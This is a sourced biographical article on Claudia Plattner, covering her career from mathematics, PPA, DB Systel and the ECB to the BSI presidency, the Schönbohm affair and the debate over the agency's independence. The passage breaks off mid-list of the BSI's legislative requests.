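# Claudia Plattner: her career from mathematics and corporate IT to the presidency of Germany's BSI

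## Who is Claudia Plattner, and how did she get from mathematics into IT?

Claudia Plattner (born in Mainz in 1973) is a German mathematician and IT manager. Since 1 July 2023 she has been president of the Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI), Germany's civilian cybersecurity agency. She is the first woman in the post. She has a degree in mathematics from the Technical University of Darmstadt and a master's in applied mathematics from Tulane University in New Orleans. She worked for PPA GmbH, which analyses financial data, and then became Chief Information Officer (CIO), responsible for internal IT systems, at DB Systel, the IT provider of the railway group Deutsche Bahn. On 1 July 2021 she moved to the European Central Bank (ECB) as Director General Information Systems, the head of its IT department. She took over the BSI after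 its previous president, Arne Schönbohm, had lost the post in a public dispute.

Most of this outline comes from two short official texts, the BSI's biography of its president and the ECB's (2021) notice of her appointment there. They agree on her degrees and on DB Systel. A third biography appears in *Auf dem Weg zur Cybernation Deutschland* (2026), the programme entry for a keynote she gave at the cybersecurity research centre ATHENE in March 2026. It repeats the BSI's wording almost line for line, so it doesn't independently confirm her earlier career. The best source on how she came to mathematics, and what she thinks she got out of it, is Astrid Ludwig's portrait in the April 2024 issue of TU Darmstadt's magazine *hoch³*, which relies largely on Plattner's own recollections.

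### The agency she leads

The BSI began work on 1 January 1991. It has its headquarters in Bonn and further sites in Freital, near Dresden, and in Saarbrücken. Its first duty is to protect the federal government's own systems. BSI staff watch the government's networks for intrusions, fend off attacks, develop encryption for federal IT and help protect classified information. The agency reports on this work each year to the Committee on Internal Affairs of the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

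A national IT situation centre runs around the clock and is the place to report attacks. Martin Pasbrig, a BSI official, described how it works to the Cologne group of the German Informatics Society in a slide deck, GI Regionalgruppe Köln's *Aktuelle Cybersicherheitslage* (2025). Analysts sort and filter what comes in, look for connections, and condense the result into daily, weekly, monthly and annual assessments. Each assessment sets out the facts, then a judgement of how serious they are, then the measures to take. A separate team, CERT-Bund (the federal computer emergency response team), handles the incidents themselves.

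The BSI has relied heavily on persuasion in dealing with companies and private citizens. It warns the public about malicious software and security holes in products. When criminals use ransomware to encrypt a victim's data and demand money for the key, the BSI advises the victim not to pay. It also publishes IT-Grundschutz ("IT baseline protection"), a collection of security guidelines more than 4,800 pages long. Organisations that follow the guidelines can apply for a certificate to prove it. IT products can also be certified after laboratories accredited by the BSI test them against published criteria. In 2012 the BSI and Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, set up the Alliance for Cyber Security for exchange among firms. The alliance had more than 6,800 member institutions in 2023.

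The BSI's work now involves more compulsion. In November 2025 the Bundestag passed a law to implement NIS2, the European Union's directive on network and information security. The law extends security duties to many more companies and authorities and requires them to report cyberattacks to the BSI within 24 hours. The BSI can impose fines for serious violations. A draft German law would also put the BSI in charge of supervising connected products, meaning devices and software that link to a network, and provides 141 posts for this (Seyfferth, 2026, *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz*). The underlying EU rules already require firms to report, so the German law is late on that point.

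Ludwig put the BSI's staff at about 1,500 in spring 2024, and the agency's undated *organisational overview* gives around 1,650. Pasbrig's slides of November 2025 list 1,785 posts, the latest firm figure for the agency's size, though some posts may be vacant. The 141 posts in the draft law would add about 8 per cent to that total.

The same slides put the budget at 237.9 million euros for 2024. Spending is set to climb well above that if parliament follows the draft budget for 2027, which the federal cabinet adopted in July 2026. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) picks out two of the BSI's budget lines:

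| Budget line in the 2027 draft | Million euros | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist administrative spending | 153.7 | +58.4 |
| IT equipment and software | 93.9 | +50.6 |

These two lines total 247.6 million euros, more than the agency's entire budget three years earlier. Bitkom, an association whose members sell IT, welcomes the increase but notes that the budget plan does not detail how the BSI will distribute the extra money.

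The BSI is separate from the police and the intelligence services. If ransomware shuts down a town hall, the police look for the culprits, while the BSI investigates how the attackers got in and who else has the same vulnerability. Espionage abroad belongs to the foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), and counter-espionage at home to the domestic one, the Verfassungsschutz. The BSI grew out of the BND's cipher department, but Germany separated the two functions when it founded the agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, by contrast, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Since April 2011, the German authorities have pooled what they know about attacks in the National Cyber Defence Centre, based at the BSI.

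The BSI describes itself as both "part of the Federal Ministry of the Interior" and an "independent and neutral body", and says this makes it unique among its counterparts in the EU. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile because, according to Pasbrig's slides, the Interior Ministry and the newer Digital Ministry exercise *Fachaufsicht* over the BSI. Under German administrative law, this means they supervise the substance of its work and can normally give it instructions. Any independence the BSI has therefore comes more from professional practice than from legal status.

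The Interior Ministry also has a conflict of interest. It funds a second technical agency, the Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector (ZITiS), which would receive 103.6 million euros under the 2027 draft budget. ZITiS develops tools that let police and domestic intelligence access digital evidence and intercept communications. An unknown flaw in a phone can help with that work, but the BSI's job is to get the flaw fixed. Critics have long argued that the BSI should therefore not answer to the Interior Ministry.

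The Digital Ministry's organisation chart, issued on 1 May (BMDS, 2026), also lists Plattner as "CISO Bund", the chief information security officer for the federal administration, with the office located in the BSI. The BSI itself is an agency of a different ministry.

### From mechanical engineering to mathematics

Plattner first enrolled at Darmstadt in mechanical engineering but, as she told Ludwig, noticed fairly soon that the subject did not really interest her. She was more interested in the mathematics lectures of one professor, Karl Graf Finck von Finckenstein. She calls them wonderful and says they made her realise that her heart belonged to the "beauty and elegance of mathematics". She switched to mathematics in time for the summer semester, after a single term of engineering.

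Her Darmstadt degree was a *Diplom*, which preceded the bachelor's and master's system in Germany and corresponds roughly to a master's. This is why the ECB credits her with two master's degrees, one from each university, while the BSI lists "a degree in mathematics" from Darmstadt and a master's from Tulane. The Tulane degree is in applied mathematics, which uses mathematical models to solve practical problems. Neither the ECB nor the BSI gives a year for either degree or the subject of a thesis.

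In the portrait, Plattner says that people need others who believe in their abilities, and that the mathematics department gave her this feeling after she had dropped her first choice of subject. She describes the department as "home".

Plattner says she benefits every day from her education at Darmstadt. She describes mathematics as a clear science with few shades of grey, in which an answer is either right or wrong. Studying it strengthened her ability to keep different things apart, structure a problem clearly, and then solve it. Ludwig adds that this still shapes how she approaches her work.

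Plattner's claim is about habits of thought. She does not say that she uses any particular piece of mathematics at the BSI, and the president of an agency this size would rarely need to. She was also looking back some decades later, in a magazine whose readers include the university's students and graduates, and nobody can test the claim because nobody knows how her career would have gone with an engineering degree. Part of it is still easy to believe, because a large part of learning to write proofs is learning to separate questions that look alike, and that skill is useful to anyone who has to work out which of many faults in a computer system matters.

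The clear division between right and wrong in mathematics transfers less well to the BSI, where much of the work is judgement under uncertainty. Its situation centre has to judge how serious a situation is from incomplete reports, and the agency has to decide when a flaw in a product justifies a public warning. Plattner does seem to carry her preference for clarity into how she talks. She told Ludwig that as president she tries to be clear and authentic and does not shy away from plain words.

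The BSI lists mathematicians among its staff, alongside computer scientists and physicists. The usual route from mathematics into IT is cryptography, the design and analysis of methods for keeping messages secret, which is largely applied mathematics. Gerhard Schabhüser, vice president when Plattner arrived, took that route: he studied mathematics in Münster, joined the BSI in its founding year, worked on cryptographic procedures and later headed the department for cryptography and scientific foundations. Plattner came through corporate IT departments, and neither her official biography nor the Darmstadt portrait mentions any work in cryptography.

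### The PPA years

Plattner got into computing through a friend, a fellow student who founded a company. She worked in its IT department for several years. She counts this friend, too, among the people who believed in her abilities. The TU Darmstadt portrait names neither the friend nor the company.

The firm was probably PPA GmbH. According to the ECB notice, she held "several positions, including various managerial roles" there before DB Systel. The notice describes PPA as a private company dealing with financial data analysis and benchmarks, which compare one company's figures with those of others. The consultancy OMMAX, which advised PPA when its owners were preparing to sell, gives PPA's full name as PPA Gesellschaft für Finanzanalyse und Benchmarks mbH and says it was founded in 2000 and is based in Darmstadt. A company founded in her university town when she was in her mid-twenties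 fits the story of the fellow student well, but the identification is an inference, because none of these sources links the founder in the portrait to PPA by name.

PPA digitises corporate data for other companies. OMMAX puts its workforce at more than 150, with a second location in Zurich. As an adviser, OMMAX had a reason to present the company favourably, and its figures describe PPA around the time of the planned sale, so they are a poor guide to its size when Plattner worked there. In a business that processes data for customers, the IT department maintains the systems that do this work, so a failure there stops the company from delivering, which is not true of every firm's internal IT.

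No official source dates her time at PPA. The company did not exist before 2000, and she was already CIO at DB Systel by 8 January 2021, the date of the ECB notice. Her BSI biography credits her with more than 20 years of experience in IT functions. Counted back from her first day as president, that puts the start of her IT career in 2003 or earlier. But the biography is undated, and the same phrase was still in use for the March 2026 keynote, so she may have started as late as early 2006. If PPA was her first IT employer, as the portrait suggests, she joined it between 2000 and 2006.

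The public record doesn't show which posts she held at PPA, how many people she managed or what systems she was responsible for. The BSI's biography omits PPA and begins its list of employers with DB Systel. The ECB's phrase about managerial roles is therefore the main evidence that she was already leading people before she joined DB Systel.

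## What did she run at Deutsche Bahn and the European Central Bank?

After PPA, Plattner went to Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway group, where she rose to CIO of DB Systel. No official source gives the date she joined the group or became CIO. The earliest firm date for her as CIO is 17 January 2019, when she was due to give a guest talk to a seminar on e-business. The University of Marburg's notice for the talk, *Digital Enterprise* (2019), lists her as CIO of DB Systel. She was still CIO when the ECB announced her appointment on 8 January 2021, so she held the post for about two years or longer.

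Before that she was enterprise architecture manager at DB Cargo, the group's rail freight company, according to *ECB hires Claudia Plattner as new IT director*, a trade-press report from FinTech Futures. An enterprise architect plans which systems a company runs and how they fit together, which is useful preparation for a CIO. The report gives neither dates nor a source for the job, and the official biographies leave it out. The report also fills a gap in her PPA years, listing almost five years as head of financial statement data processing.

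### One CIO among several

Plattner headed neither DB Systel nor Deutsche Bahn's IT as a whole, though her title at DB Systel could suggest otherwise. Deutsche Bahn has about 800 subsidiaries and more than 320,000 employees, according to Schneider and Sturm's *Taking Inspiration from Others*, and Plattner spoke of "fellow CIOs" in the group. Christa Koenen, chief executive of DB Systel since 2015, also became CIO of the whole group in 2018, according to *Infusing the Enterprise with Innovation*, an interview on the website of Amazon Web Services, DB Systel's cloud supplier. Koenen moved to the management board of the logistics company DB Schenker on 1 September 2021, two months after Plattner had started at the ECB, according to WB Collaborative's *Christa Koenen*.

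Exactly what she headed is less clear. The CIO of an IT supplier would normally run only the supplier's own IT. The ECB's 2021 notice describes a wider job, managing the unit "responsible for digitalising and modernising the internal IT system of Deutsche Bahn". BNN Bloomberg says she modernised "the company's IT systems", which could mean those of DB Systel or its parent. She most likely led a unit inside DB Systel whose work also reached people elsewhere in the group. None of these accounts gives the unit's headcount or budget.

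DB Systel is wholly owned by Deutsche Bahn, has its headquarters in Frankfurt and works for all the group's companies (DB Systel, *Strong rail needs a strong digital partner*). According to a company presentation (DB Systel, 2019), it had 4,400 staff in May 2019 and revenue of 1.04 billion euros in 2018. Its helpdesk took 40,000 calls a month. It also supported 100,000 Microsoft Office 365 users at the railway and planned to add another 100,000 at two sister companies.

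The abstract for Marburg opens with the remark that very few companies build enough momentum to carry out digital change. It then describes Deutsche Bahn as a "huge, state owned, dinosaur of a company" that suddenly thinks of itself as a start-up. By then, DB Systel was some years into two large changes of its own.

### Out of the data centres

The first was a move to the public cloud, where a customer rents computing power and storage from an outside provider instead of owning the machines. In March 2013 DB Systel ran two data centres with over 3,300 servers and about 500 applications, according to an earlier presentation (DB Systel, 2013). *Digitalisierung bei der DB* (Koenen, 2019), an article for a railway trade magazine, reports that these then grew to almost 7,000 servers and more than 800 applications. The 2019 presentation gives only 600 applications, so the company probably counted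 them differently each time.

Koenen says Deutsche Bahn negotiated for months with one of the largest cloud providers and made data security under German law a condition. At the end of 2016 the company sold its data centre in Berlin-Mahlsdorf. Gualter Barbas Baptista, a DB Systel consultant, explained in The Stack's *How a platform focus helped Deutsche Bahn* that it then rented the infrastructure back until the applications had moved out. The old centres had become slow, hard to expand and steadily more expensive. Deutsche Bahn aimed to have about 80 per cent of the Mahlsdorf applications in the cloud by 2022.

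By May 2019, 200 of DB Systel's 600 applications ran in the cloud. During the pandemic, Koenen told AWS that the company would hand over its data centres at the end of the year, a year ahead of plan. Phil Le-Brun, a strategist at AWS, later wrote in his introduction to the blog post by Schneider and Sturm, two DB Systel employees, that the migration finished 18 months faster than expected.

Baptista says the main aim was "to clean up the data centres", and that many of the systems were old or monolithic, meaning built as a single block that is hard to change or enlarge in parts. DB Systel moved many of these more or less as they were, so the early finish shows how quickly the company emptied its data centres more than how far it modernised its software. Baptista does credit the move with preparing the ground for later modernisation.

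During the pandemic, DB Systel raised the capacity of its virtual private network, the encrypted connection through which staff reach company systems from home, from 12,000 simultaneous users to 60,000 within a couple of weeks. Koenen attributes this to the cloud and the new organisation together. Plattner was CIO at the time, and remote access for employees is clearly internal IT, but Koenen does not say who ran the expansion.

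### Teams without middle managers

The second change was to the company's structure. According to Schneider and Sturm, the cloud alone would not have helped much. Even when AWS released a service that customers could switch on with a few clicks, DB Systel needed months to make it available because so many departments had to agree. Other companies in the group got tired of waiting and bought such services themselves.

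DB Systel decided in 2014 to change the whole company, and later chose to replace its hierarchy with self-organised teams of at most nine members. In each team, a "product owner" collects the customer's requirements and watches the finances, an "agility master" develops the team, and the remaining members do the technical work. Koenen stresses that all three roles carry some of the leadership. To make the change, staff listed 110 typical management tasks, including holiday planning, salaries and budget control, and assigned each one to a team member or to the whole team. Middle management became redundant. The company's leaders still set the goals, and each team decides how to reach them.

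In early 2019 Koenen put the number of employees at 3,900. Almost half had begun to work this way, and she expected there to be 500 to 600 teams eventually. Schneider and Sturm later counted more than 550. Koenen wrote that such methods would probably play a smaller part elsewhere in the railway, in safety-related areas with strict legal rules.

The published results include higher job satisfaction, fewer departures and 20 per cent more revenue, but the AWS blog gives no base year for the revenue figure. Revenue is also an odd measure of success for an internal supplier, since DB Systel's comes largely from other companies in the same group. Higher revenue may mean that those companies got more and better IT, or just that they paid more for it. The results need outside confirmation, which neither AWS page provides, because AWS wants other firms to move to its cloud and the DB Systel employees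 quoted on its site were describing their own work.

Little of this can be credited to Plattner personally. DB Systel chose its new direction in 2014 and sold the data centre in 2016, both well before the earliest confirmed date for her as CIO. Koenen, Schneider and Sturm, and Baptista all describe the changes without naming her. She held a senior post while most of the applications were moved and was in charge of modernising internal IT, so she was almost certainly involved, but the extent of her role is unknown.

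### The "data universe"

The project most clearly linked to her is a shared platform for company data. She describes it in *DB Systel puts Deutsche Bahn on track for agile digital transformation*, an undated customer story from the software company Tableau. Preparing reports by hand took too long, so Plattner and her team turned to Tableau's product, which shows data as interactive charts. She wanted everyone to work from "one version of the truth", in a single "data universe" that all DB Systel employees could explore securely.

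In large companies, departments often keep separate spreadsheets of the same thing, such as system failures, so a meeting about failures begins with an argument over whose numbers are right. With a common source, people can go straight to the cause. Plattner says that when CIOs of other group companies asked her in meetings for an urgent analysis of a performance figure, she could produce it on the spot, and the discussion moved on to solutions.

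Tableau says its software has 600 users at DB Systel and more than 5,000 across the group. DB Systel had 5,100 employees by then, so roughly one in eight used a tool that was open to all of them, although a DB Systel enterprise architect said adoption was doubling every three months. The most concrete saving is in the service quality reports that DB Systel sends to customers such as the rail freight company. One of these used to take an employee two days a month and now takes 15 minutes, according to Karolina Schäfer, who was responsible for internal reporting.

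These figures come from a supplier's story about a satisfied customer, which doesn't mention what the software cost or what went wrong. The story is still reasonable evidence that Plattner sponsored the platform and explained it in public. The maintenance depots and more than 500 station managers in the same story also used Tableau's software, but the employee who describes their work ran a different DB Systel product, and nothing connects Plattner with it.

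### Two years at the European Central Bank

Plattner was Director General Information Systems at the ECB for exactly two years, from 1 July 2021 to the end of June 2023.

This post was broader than the one at DB Systel. The directorate develops and supports the ECB's own information and communication systems and those it shares with national central banks. These include the central banks of the euro area, which form the Eurosystem together with the ECB, and those of EU countries that have kept their own currency. A fault in a shared system can disrupt work in many countries at once.

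The directorate's other duty is governance, which means setting the rules for IT rather than building it. ECB (2023), the notice of her departure, lists IT architecture, which determines how systems are built and connected, and security policies, which set out how the bank protects them. In most organisations, such policies cover matters like who may have access to what. The directorate also provides the governance structure for the common systems, a shared framework within which central banks with their own IT departments have to work. The two ECB notices give no staff numbers or budget for the directorate, and the 2023 notice does not credit her with any particular project.

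CIONET's *Claudia Plattner, Director General for Information Systems at ECB* (2022), an interview from August of that year, covers her plans for robotic process automation. This software does repetitive office work by operating existing programs much as a person would, for instance copying figures from one form to another. The aim was to automate all such tasks and to extend digitalisation beyond the IT department to the bank's other business areas. Plattner also spoke about keeping skilled staff. She said most people were at the bank for the same reason as she was: "we want to give something back".

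The other was *Let's get digital on inflation, climate and the euro* (2022), an episode of the ECB's own podcast. Its longest main chapter, about six minutes, was on nowcasting, which uses faster data to estimate where the economy stands today. Official statistics on growth or prices appear weeks or months late, and a central bank must set interest rates in the meantime. Other chapters covered women in IT, data on climate risks in the financial system, and the digital euro, a planned electronic form of central bank money. None of the listed chapters was about cybersecurity.

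### How much of it was security?

No account of Plattner's work at Deutsche Bahn mentions a specific security task, though anyone who runs IT for a large organisation has to deal with security. DB Systel scanned two million emails a day for spam in 2019, and a platform that opens company data to thousands of employees has to control what each of them may see. The group CIO has been responsible for IT security across the group since at least 2021, when Bernd Rattey took that post, according to AIDAQ's conference profile *Bernd Rattey*. If responsibilities were divided the same way under Koenen, group-wide IT security was never part of Plattner's job.

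Plattner's post at the ECB explicitly included security. When the bank later appointed Alain Busac to it, QA Financial's *ECB names new digital chief as QA climbs the priority ladder* described the job as delivering major IT modernisation projects and ensuring that the bank's cybersecurity policies took effect. There is no public record of how Plattner divided her time between the two. In her interviews she talks mostly about modernisation, but a central bank has good reason not to discuss its defences in public.

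Most of her documented work at both organisations was general IT management: replacing old systems, making data usable and keeping skilled people. By 2023 she had also been accountable for a central bank's security rules for two years, which is a serious responsibility. There is no public sign that she had led a team that hunts for intruders or worked as a specialist in attacks and defences.

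## Why was she chosen to lead the BSI in 2023?

The Interior Ministry's official reason for choosing Plattner was her IT security expertise and her management experience at the ECB. The federal government gave this reason in June 2023 in *Abberufung und Versetzung des früheren Präsidenten*, a written answer to parliamentary questions from the opposition CDU/CSU. The ministry had no job description for the post and did not advertise it, so outsiders cannot compare her with a list of requirements or with other candidates. The BSI needed a new president because Interior Minister Nancy Faeser had suspended the previous one, Arne Schönbohm, over allegations that the ministry's own inquiry later failed to support.

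### The Schönbohm affair

Schönbohm, who has a business degree and has written books on IT security, became president of the BSI in February 2016. In 2012 he had co-founded the Cyber-Sicherheitsrat Deutschland ("Cyber Security Council Germany"), a private association with an official-sounding name, and was its first chairman. He left it in 2016. In 2019 the ministry told the BSI to look into the association's alleged closeness to Russia, and Schönbohm ordered his staff to stop appearing jointly with it. In 2020 the association admitted as a member Protelion, the German subsidiary of a Russian company founded by a former member of the KGB. The Munich regional court (LG München I) set out most of this history in *Teilerfolg einer Unterlassungsklage gegen Äußerungen in Fernsehberichterstattung über Kontakte zu russischem Geheimdienst* (2024).

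Despite his own order, Schönbohm spoke at the association's tenth anniversary on 8 September 2022. The ministry had approved the talk in advance, but not its text.

On 7 October 2022 the public broadcaster ZDF showed an episode of its satirical programme *ZDF Magazin Royale* about Protelion. The presenter, Jan Böhmermann, linked Schönbohm to Russian intelligence through the company and the association. Before the broadcast, the editors had asked the BSI whether Schönbohm had been in contact with Russian intelligence services while he chaired the association, and the BSI replied that he had not "knowingly" done so. Böhmermann mocked that word on air and ended by calling Schönbohm a danger to Germany's cybersecurity. The programme included some awkward material about the association, such as a clip in which a later president said that of course one talked to Russia's intelligence services too.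 But viewers did not learn that Protelion had joined the association four years after Schönbohm left.

Within days the ministry had taken over the BSI's press work on the matter. It proposed that Schönbohm head the federal academy for public administration, which trains civil servants. He declined and asked for disciplinary proceedings against himself so that he could answer the allegations, according to a Bundestag paper of October 2023. On 18 October Faeser barred him from carrying out his duties. Verfassungsblog's *Erschüttertes Vertrauen* (2022) quotes the ministry's reason, which was that the allegations had lastingly damaged public trust in his neutrality and impartiality. The government later said that it had also acted to protect Schönbohm and the BSI's staff, and that it had presumed him innocent throughout.

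As heise's *Magazin Royale* explains, the law did not let the ministry simply retire a BSI president, so it had to find Schönbohm another post at the same pay grade, B8. The presidency of the academy was only B6, so the ministry had the Bundestag raise the grade, moved the academy's president to another agency with his consent, and transferred Schönbohm to the academy on 1 January 2023. Schönbohm had meanwhile challenged his suspension at the administrative court in Cologne. That case became pointless when the ministry decided in December to second him away from the BSI, and the court ordered the ministry to pay the costs.

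In April 2023 the ministry told Schönbohm that it had found no grounds for disciplinary proceedings in its preliminary inquiries. The CDU/CSU asked why Faeser had not publicly cleared his name. The federal government replied that the ministry had never publicly accused him, so no statement was necessary. That answer is weak, because the ministry had publicly given the allegations as its reason for suspending him.

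Schönbohm then sued both ZDF and the ministry. In December 2024 the Munich regional court banned four statements linking him to Russian intelligence, two from the programme and two from ZDF's website, but rejected his claim for at least 100,000 euros in compensation. It also allowed Böhmermann's remark about the danger to cybersecurity, ruling that it was an opinion with some basis in fact because Schönbohm had not kept his distance from the association.

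Both sides appealed. OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag wegen Berichterstattung über angebliche Kontakte zu russischen Geheimdienstkreisen* (2026) reports that the higher regional court rejected both appeals on 16 June 2026 and did not grant leave for a further appeal. The lower court had treated the banned statements as false claims of fact. The appeal judges classed them as opinion, which German law protects more strongly, but found that they lacked a factual basis. The judges saw no sign that Schönbohm had knowingly had contact with Russian intelligence, and noted that ZDF did not claim he had. They also faulted ZDF for withholding two important facts from its viewers: the four-year gap before Protelion joined and the ministry's approval of the anniversary visit.

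Schönbohm lost his lawsuit against the ministry in January 2025. The Cologne court found much to suggest that the ministry had protected him too little, according to heise's *Ex-BSI chief Schönbohm fails with lawsuit against Federal Ministry of Interior*. But he could win only if the ministry had seriously violated his personal rights, and the judges did not find that it had. Civil servants also have no right to a particular post. Schönbohm could still ask the higher administrative court in Münster for permission to appeal.

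### The search for a successor

The ministry began looking for a successor long before its inquiry ended. The head of its central department first spoke to Plattner on 23 November 2022, five weeks after the suspension, and many more conversations followed, some with the ministry's leadership. Markus Richter, a state secretary (the rank just below the minister), knew her through work. None of the others involved in the decision had known her personally. Faeser made the choice. The BSI's staff council and vice president had no say in it, and the government maintained that the law did not require their involvement.

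Faeser announced Plattner's appointment on 7 February 2023. Eleven weeks later, the ministry told Schönbohm that it had no case against him. His successor had already been named, so the inquiry could hardly have led to his return.

In her statement, reported by Bloomberg (2023), Faeser called Plattner "an outstanding, internationally connected IT security expert with extensive management experience". Plattner would be the first woman to lead the BSI and, according to Faeser, the first to lead any of the ministry's security agencies.

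In an ECB statement published the same day, the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, said she "could not think of a better person" for the role and that Plattner would make Germany and Europe safer. A public farewell to a senior colleague is bound to be friendly, so this is only slight evidence that Plattner was suited to the job. Vice President Gerhard Schabhüser ran the BSI until she took over on 1 July, by which time it had been without a working president for more than eight months.

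### Reception

Much of the early praise expressed relief that the vacancy was ending. Achim Berg, then president of Bitkom, said in a statement that it was good news that the important post was being filled (Bitkom, 2023). He also called for a stronger, better-funded central BSI, arguing that Germany could no longer leave its many authorities to fight international attacks separately. Norbert Pohlmann, the board member for IT security at the internet industry association eco, sent congratulations and also stressed the need for a central institution (eco, 2023). Neither mentioned her qualifications. Misbah Khan and Konstantin von Notz, of the co-governing Greens, welcomed the end of a "months-long standoff" that had threatened the BSI's reputation.

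Caroline Krohn, deputy chair of LOAD, an association for liberal digital policy, said that the cybersecurity community had at first seen the choice of Plattner as a very encouraging sign.

The CDU/CSU was more sceptical. In its questions to the federal government, it asked why anyone described Plattner as an outstanding cybersecurity expert when she had only been responsible for the ECB's information systems. The government replied that she had the experience and expertise the BSI needed, but gave no example of either.

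Faeser's description of Plattner as an "outstanding expert" was generous, since her career had mostly been in general IT management. That background is a weaker objection to her appointment, because the BSI employs plenty of specialists and its president has to lead them, deal with ministers and explain the agency's advice to the public. Her predecessor, Schönbohm, did not have a technical degree.

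### A post the government can empty

Between the announcement and her first day, parliament changed the terms of the job through a bill that dealt mainly with population statistics. The bill made the heads of the BSI and of the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees "political civil servants", whom the federal president can send into temporary retirement at any time. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2023) gives the growing political importance of migration and cybersecurity as the reason. In the interior committee on 14 June 2023, the three governing parties and the CDU/CSU voted for the bill, the far-right AfD voted against it, and the Left abstained. That same month, the government answered the CDU/CSU's questions about how Faeser had treated Schönbohm.

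The Federal Civil Service Act, in the version published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2024), lists the president of the BSI among such posts, along with the heads of the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police. The rule applies to civil servants with lifetime tenure who took up their post after it was added to the list, or while a bill to add it was before parliament. The Bundestag first debated the bill to add the BSI presidency in April 2023, so Plattner's start in July was late enough for the rule to cover her.

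Ministers do use this power. In a letter to staff (Table.Briefings, *Mitarbeiterbrief der Ministerin*, 2024), Faeser reported that she had proposed to the federal president that the head of one ministry department go into temporary retirement at the end of March. The letter indicates that a second department head was to leave in the same way.

On Plattner's first working day, LOAD published a press release, *Claudia Plattner ab heute im digitalen Himmelfahrtskommando von Innenministerin Nancy Faeser* (2023), whose title describes her new job as a digital suicide mission. LOAD accused Faeser of using the change of president to curb the BSI's independence, although the governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to increase it. Krohn said that Plattner had no chance of success if she was subject to the whims of the ministry's leadership.

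The government never gave the Schönbohm affair as its reason for the new rule, and the inclusion of the migration office suggests that it had more than one case in mind. But to remove Schönbohm, the ministry had to regrade a post, reshuffle positions at the academy and pay court fees. The new rule would have made all of this unnecessary, so the experience probably played some part.

Nicolas Ziegler (2023) called the result a paradox in *Schrödingers BSI-Präsidentin?*, an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog. Plattner is supposed to lead a more independent agency and will probably have to tell uncomfortable truths, yet she holds a post that he calls the epitome of personal dependence.

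### Who decides about security gaps?

The dispute concerns both one person's job security and the Interior Ministry's conflict of interest. The police under the ministry can exploit the same security flaws that the BSI has to get fixed.

The digital-policy association D64 opposed the new rule for this reason. Its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, *Unabhängigkeit des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI)* (2024), argues that firms and citizens must be able to trust that nobody keeps security gaps open at the request of the security agencies. The entry cites no case in which this happened, but suspicion alone could discourage a company that finds a flaw from reporting it to the BSI.

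D64 wants the BSI to be as independent as Germany's data protection authorities. There are also more modest options, and Sven Herpig (2020), in *Die „Unabhängigkeit“ des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*, set out four possible reforms:

- The BSI could become the federal government's information security officer. Plattner has since received a title of this kind, CISO Bund.
- The Interior Ministry could keep only legal supervision, which would let it check whether the BSI obeys the law but not tell it what to conclude.
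- The BSI could move to another ministry. This would separate it from the police but leave it under a minister's instructions.
- The BSI could become a supreme federal authority, on the same level as the ministries instead of below one.

The first three would not by themselves protect a president from early retirement, since the power to impose it comes from the civil service law. Even a supreme authority would need its own rules on how its head can lose office.

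Journalists asked Plattner about independence at her official inauguration in Bonn, according to The Record's *Germany's new cyber chief to 'intensify and focus' work shaping European rules*. She said she was tempted to answer "Trust me, I will be heard", then acknowledged that the discussion was still going on. She wanted the BSI always to be able to "put facts on the table", where everyone could see them. She compared some issues to a cube that looks blue from the cybersecurity side and may look different from another. She thought the Interior Ministry or other parts of government had the privilege and responsibility of putting the sides together. She wanted the BSI to work with them as a partner because it could not act from the sidelines.

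Richter, speaking for the ministry, said that Plattner stood for "this independent way of bringing up these topics". That was compatible with Plattner's own position, because she claimed the right to give expert advice in public but left the final decision to the ministry. LOAD and D64 wanted much more than this. Her freedom to give such advice also depends on the ministry's goodwill, since a president who publishes unwelcome facts can now lose her post without any finding of misconduct.

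Plattner was more ambitious about Europe. She said there was no point in trying to handle cybersecurity within one nation, and compared it to telling water to stay on one side of a lake. The BSI already worked with several countries individually, but she saw the "real levers" at EU level and wanted to "intensify and focus" the agency's work on European rules. Within Germany, Richter said the government wanted the BSI to advise federal agencies and also drive improvements across the federal states, while the Federal Criminal Police would keep the lead on cybercrime.

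## What has she done as president, and what does she say about AI?

Within months of taking office, Plattner was using the slogan "Cybernation Deutschland". In her opening editorial for BSI (2023), the second issue of the agency's magazine that year, she writes that Germany must see itself as a Cybernation to withstand a very real threat. She describes cybersecurity as a task for the whole state that requires politics, business and society to work together, and presents the BSI as their "enabler, partner and helper". She also wants a "Cybermarkt Deutschland", a German market for cybersecurity, and closer cooperation between the federal government and the states.

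The editorial sets no targets or deadlines, and much of what it calls for depends on people who do not answer to the BSI. The federal states, for instance, run their own administrations. The same issue of the magazine reports a cooperation agreement with one of them, Saxony-Anhalt, in nine fields, including joint awareness campaigns and the exchange of security information. Plattner (2024) offered the states much more in *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung*, a slide deck from April of that year. The offer covered testing hardware and software, detecting attacks on the states' networks, and coordinating during incidents. According to the slides, the lack of a legal framework for permanent cooperation stood in the way.

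In early December 2026, after three years of the slogan, Plattner still considered the basic protection of German companies, authorities and operators of critical infrastructure against cyberattacks inadequate, according to *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen* (2026).

### What the BSI asked parliament for

The BSI was far more specific when the Bundestag was working on the law to implement the EU's NIS2 directive. In a written statement to the interior committee dated 10 October 2025, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages am 13.10.2025* (2025), it urged parliament to pass the law quickly because Germany was already about a year late. For the same reason, it focused on the most urgent changes and left the rest for an annex. It also told the committee that the bill did not yet fully match the threat.

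The BSI's top priority was the government's own IT. The bill treated the ministries and the Chancellery differently from the rest of the federal administration. The BSI wanted the same rules for all, because they share networks and suppliers, and one badly protected office can let attackers into the others. It also wanted its own head to be CISO Bund, the federal security chief. The holder would have direct access to the responsible minister and a say in every bill that touches on information security, and would have to report to the budget committee once a year.

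The BSI also asked for new powers outside the government's own offices:

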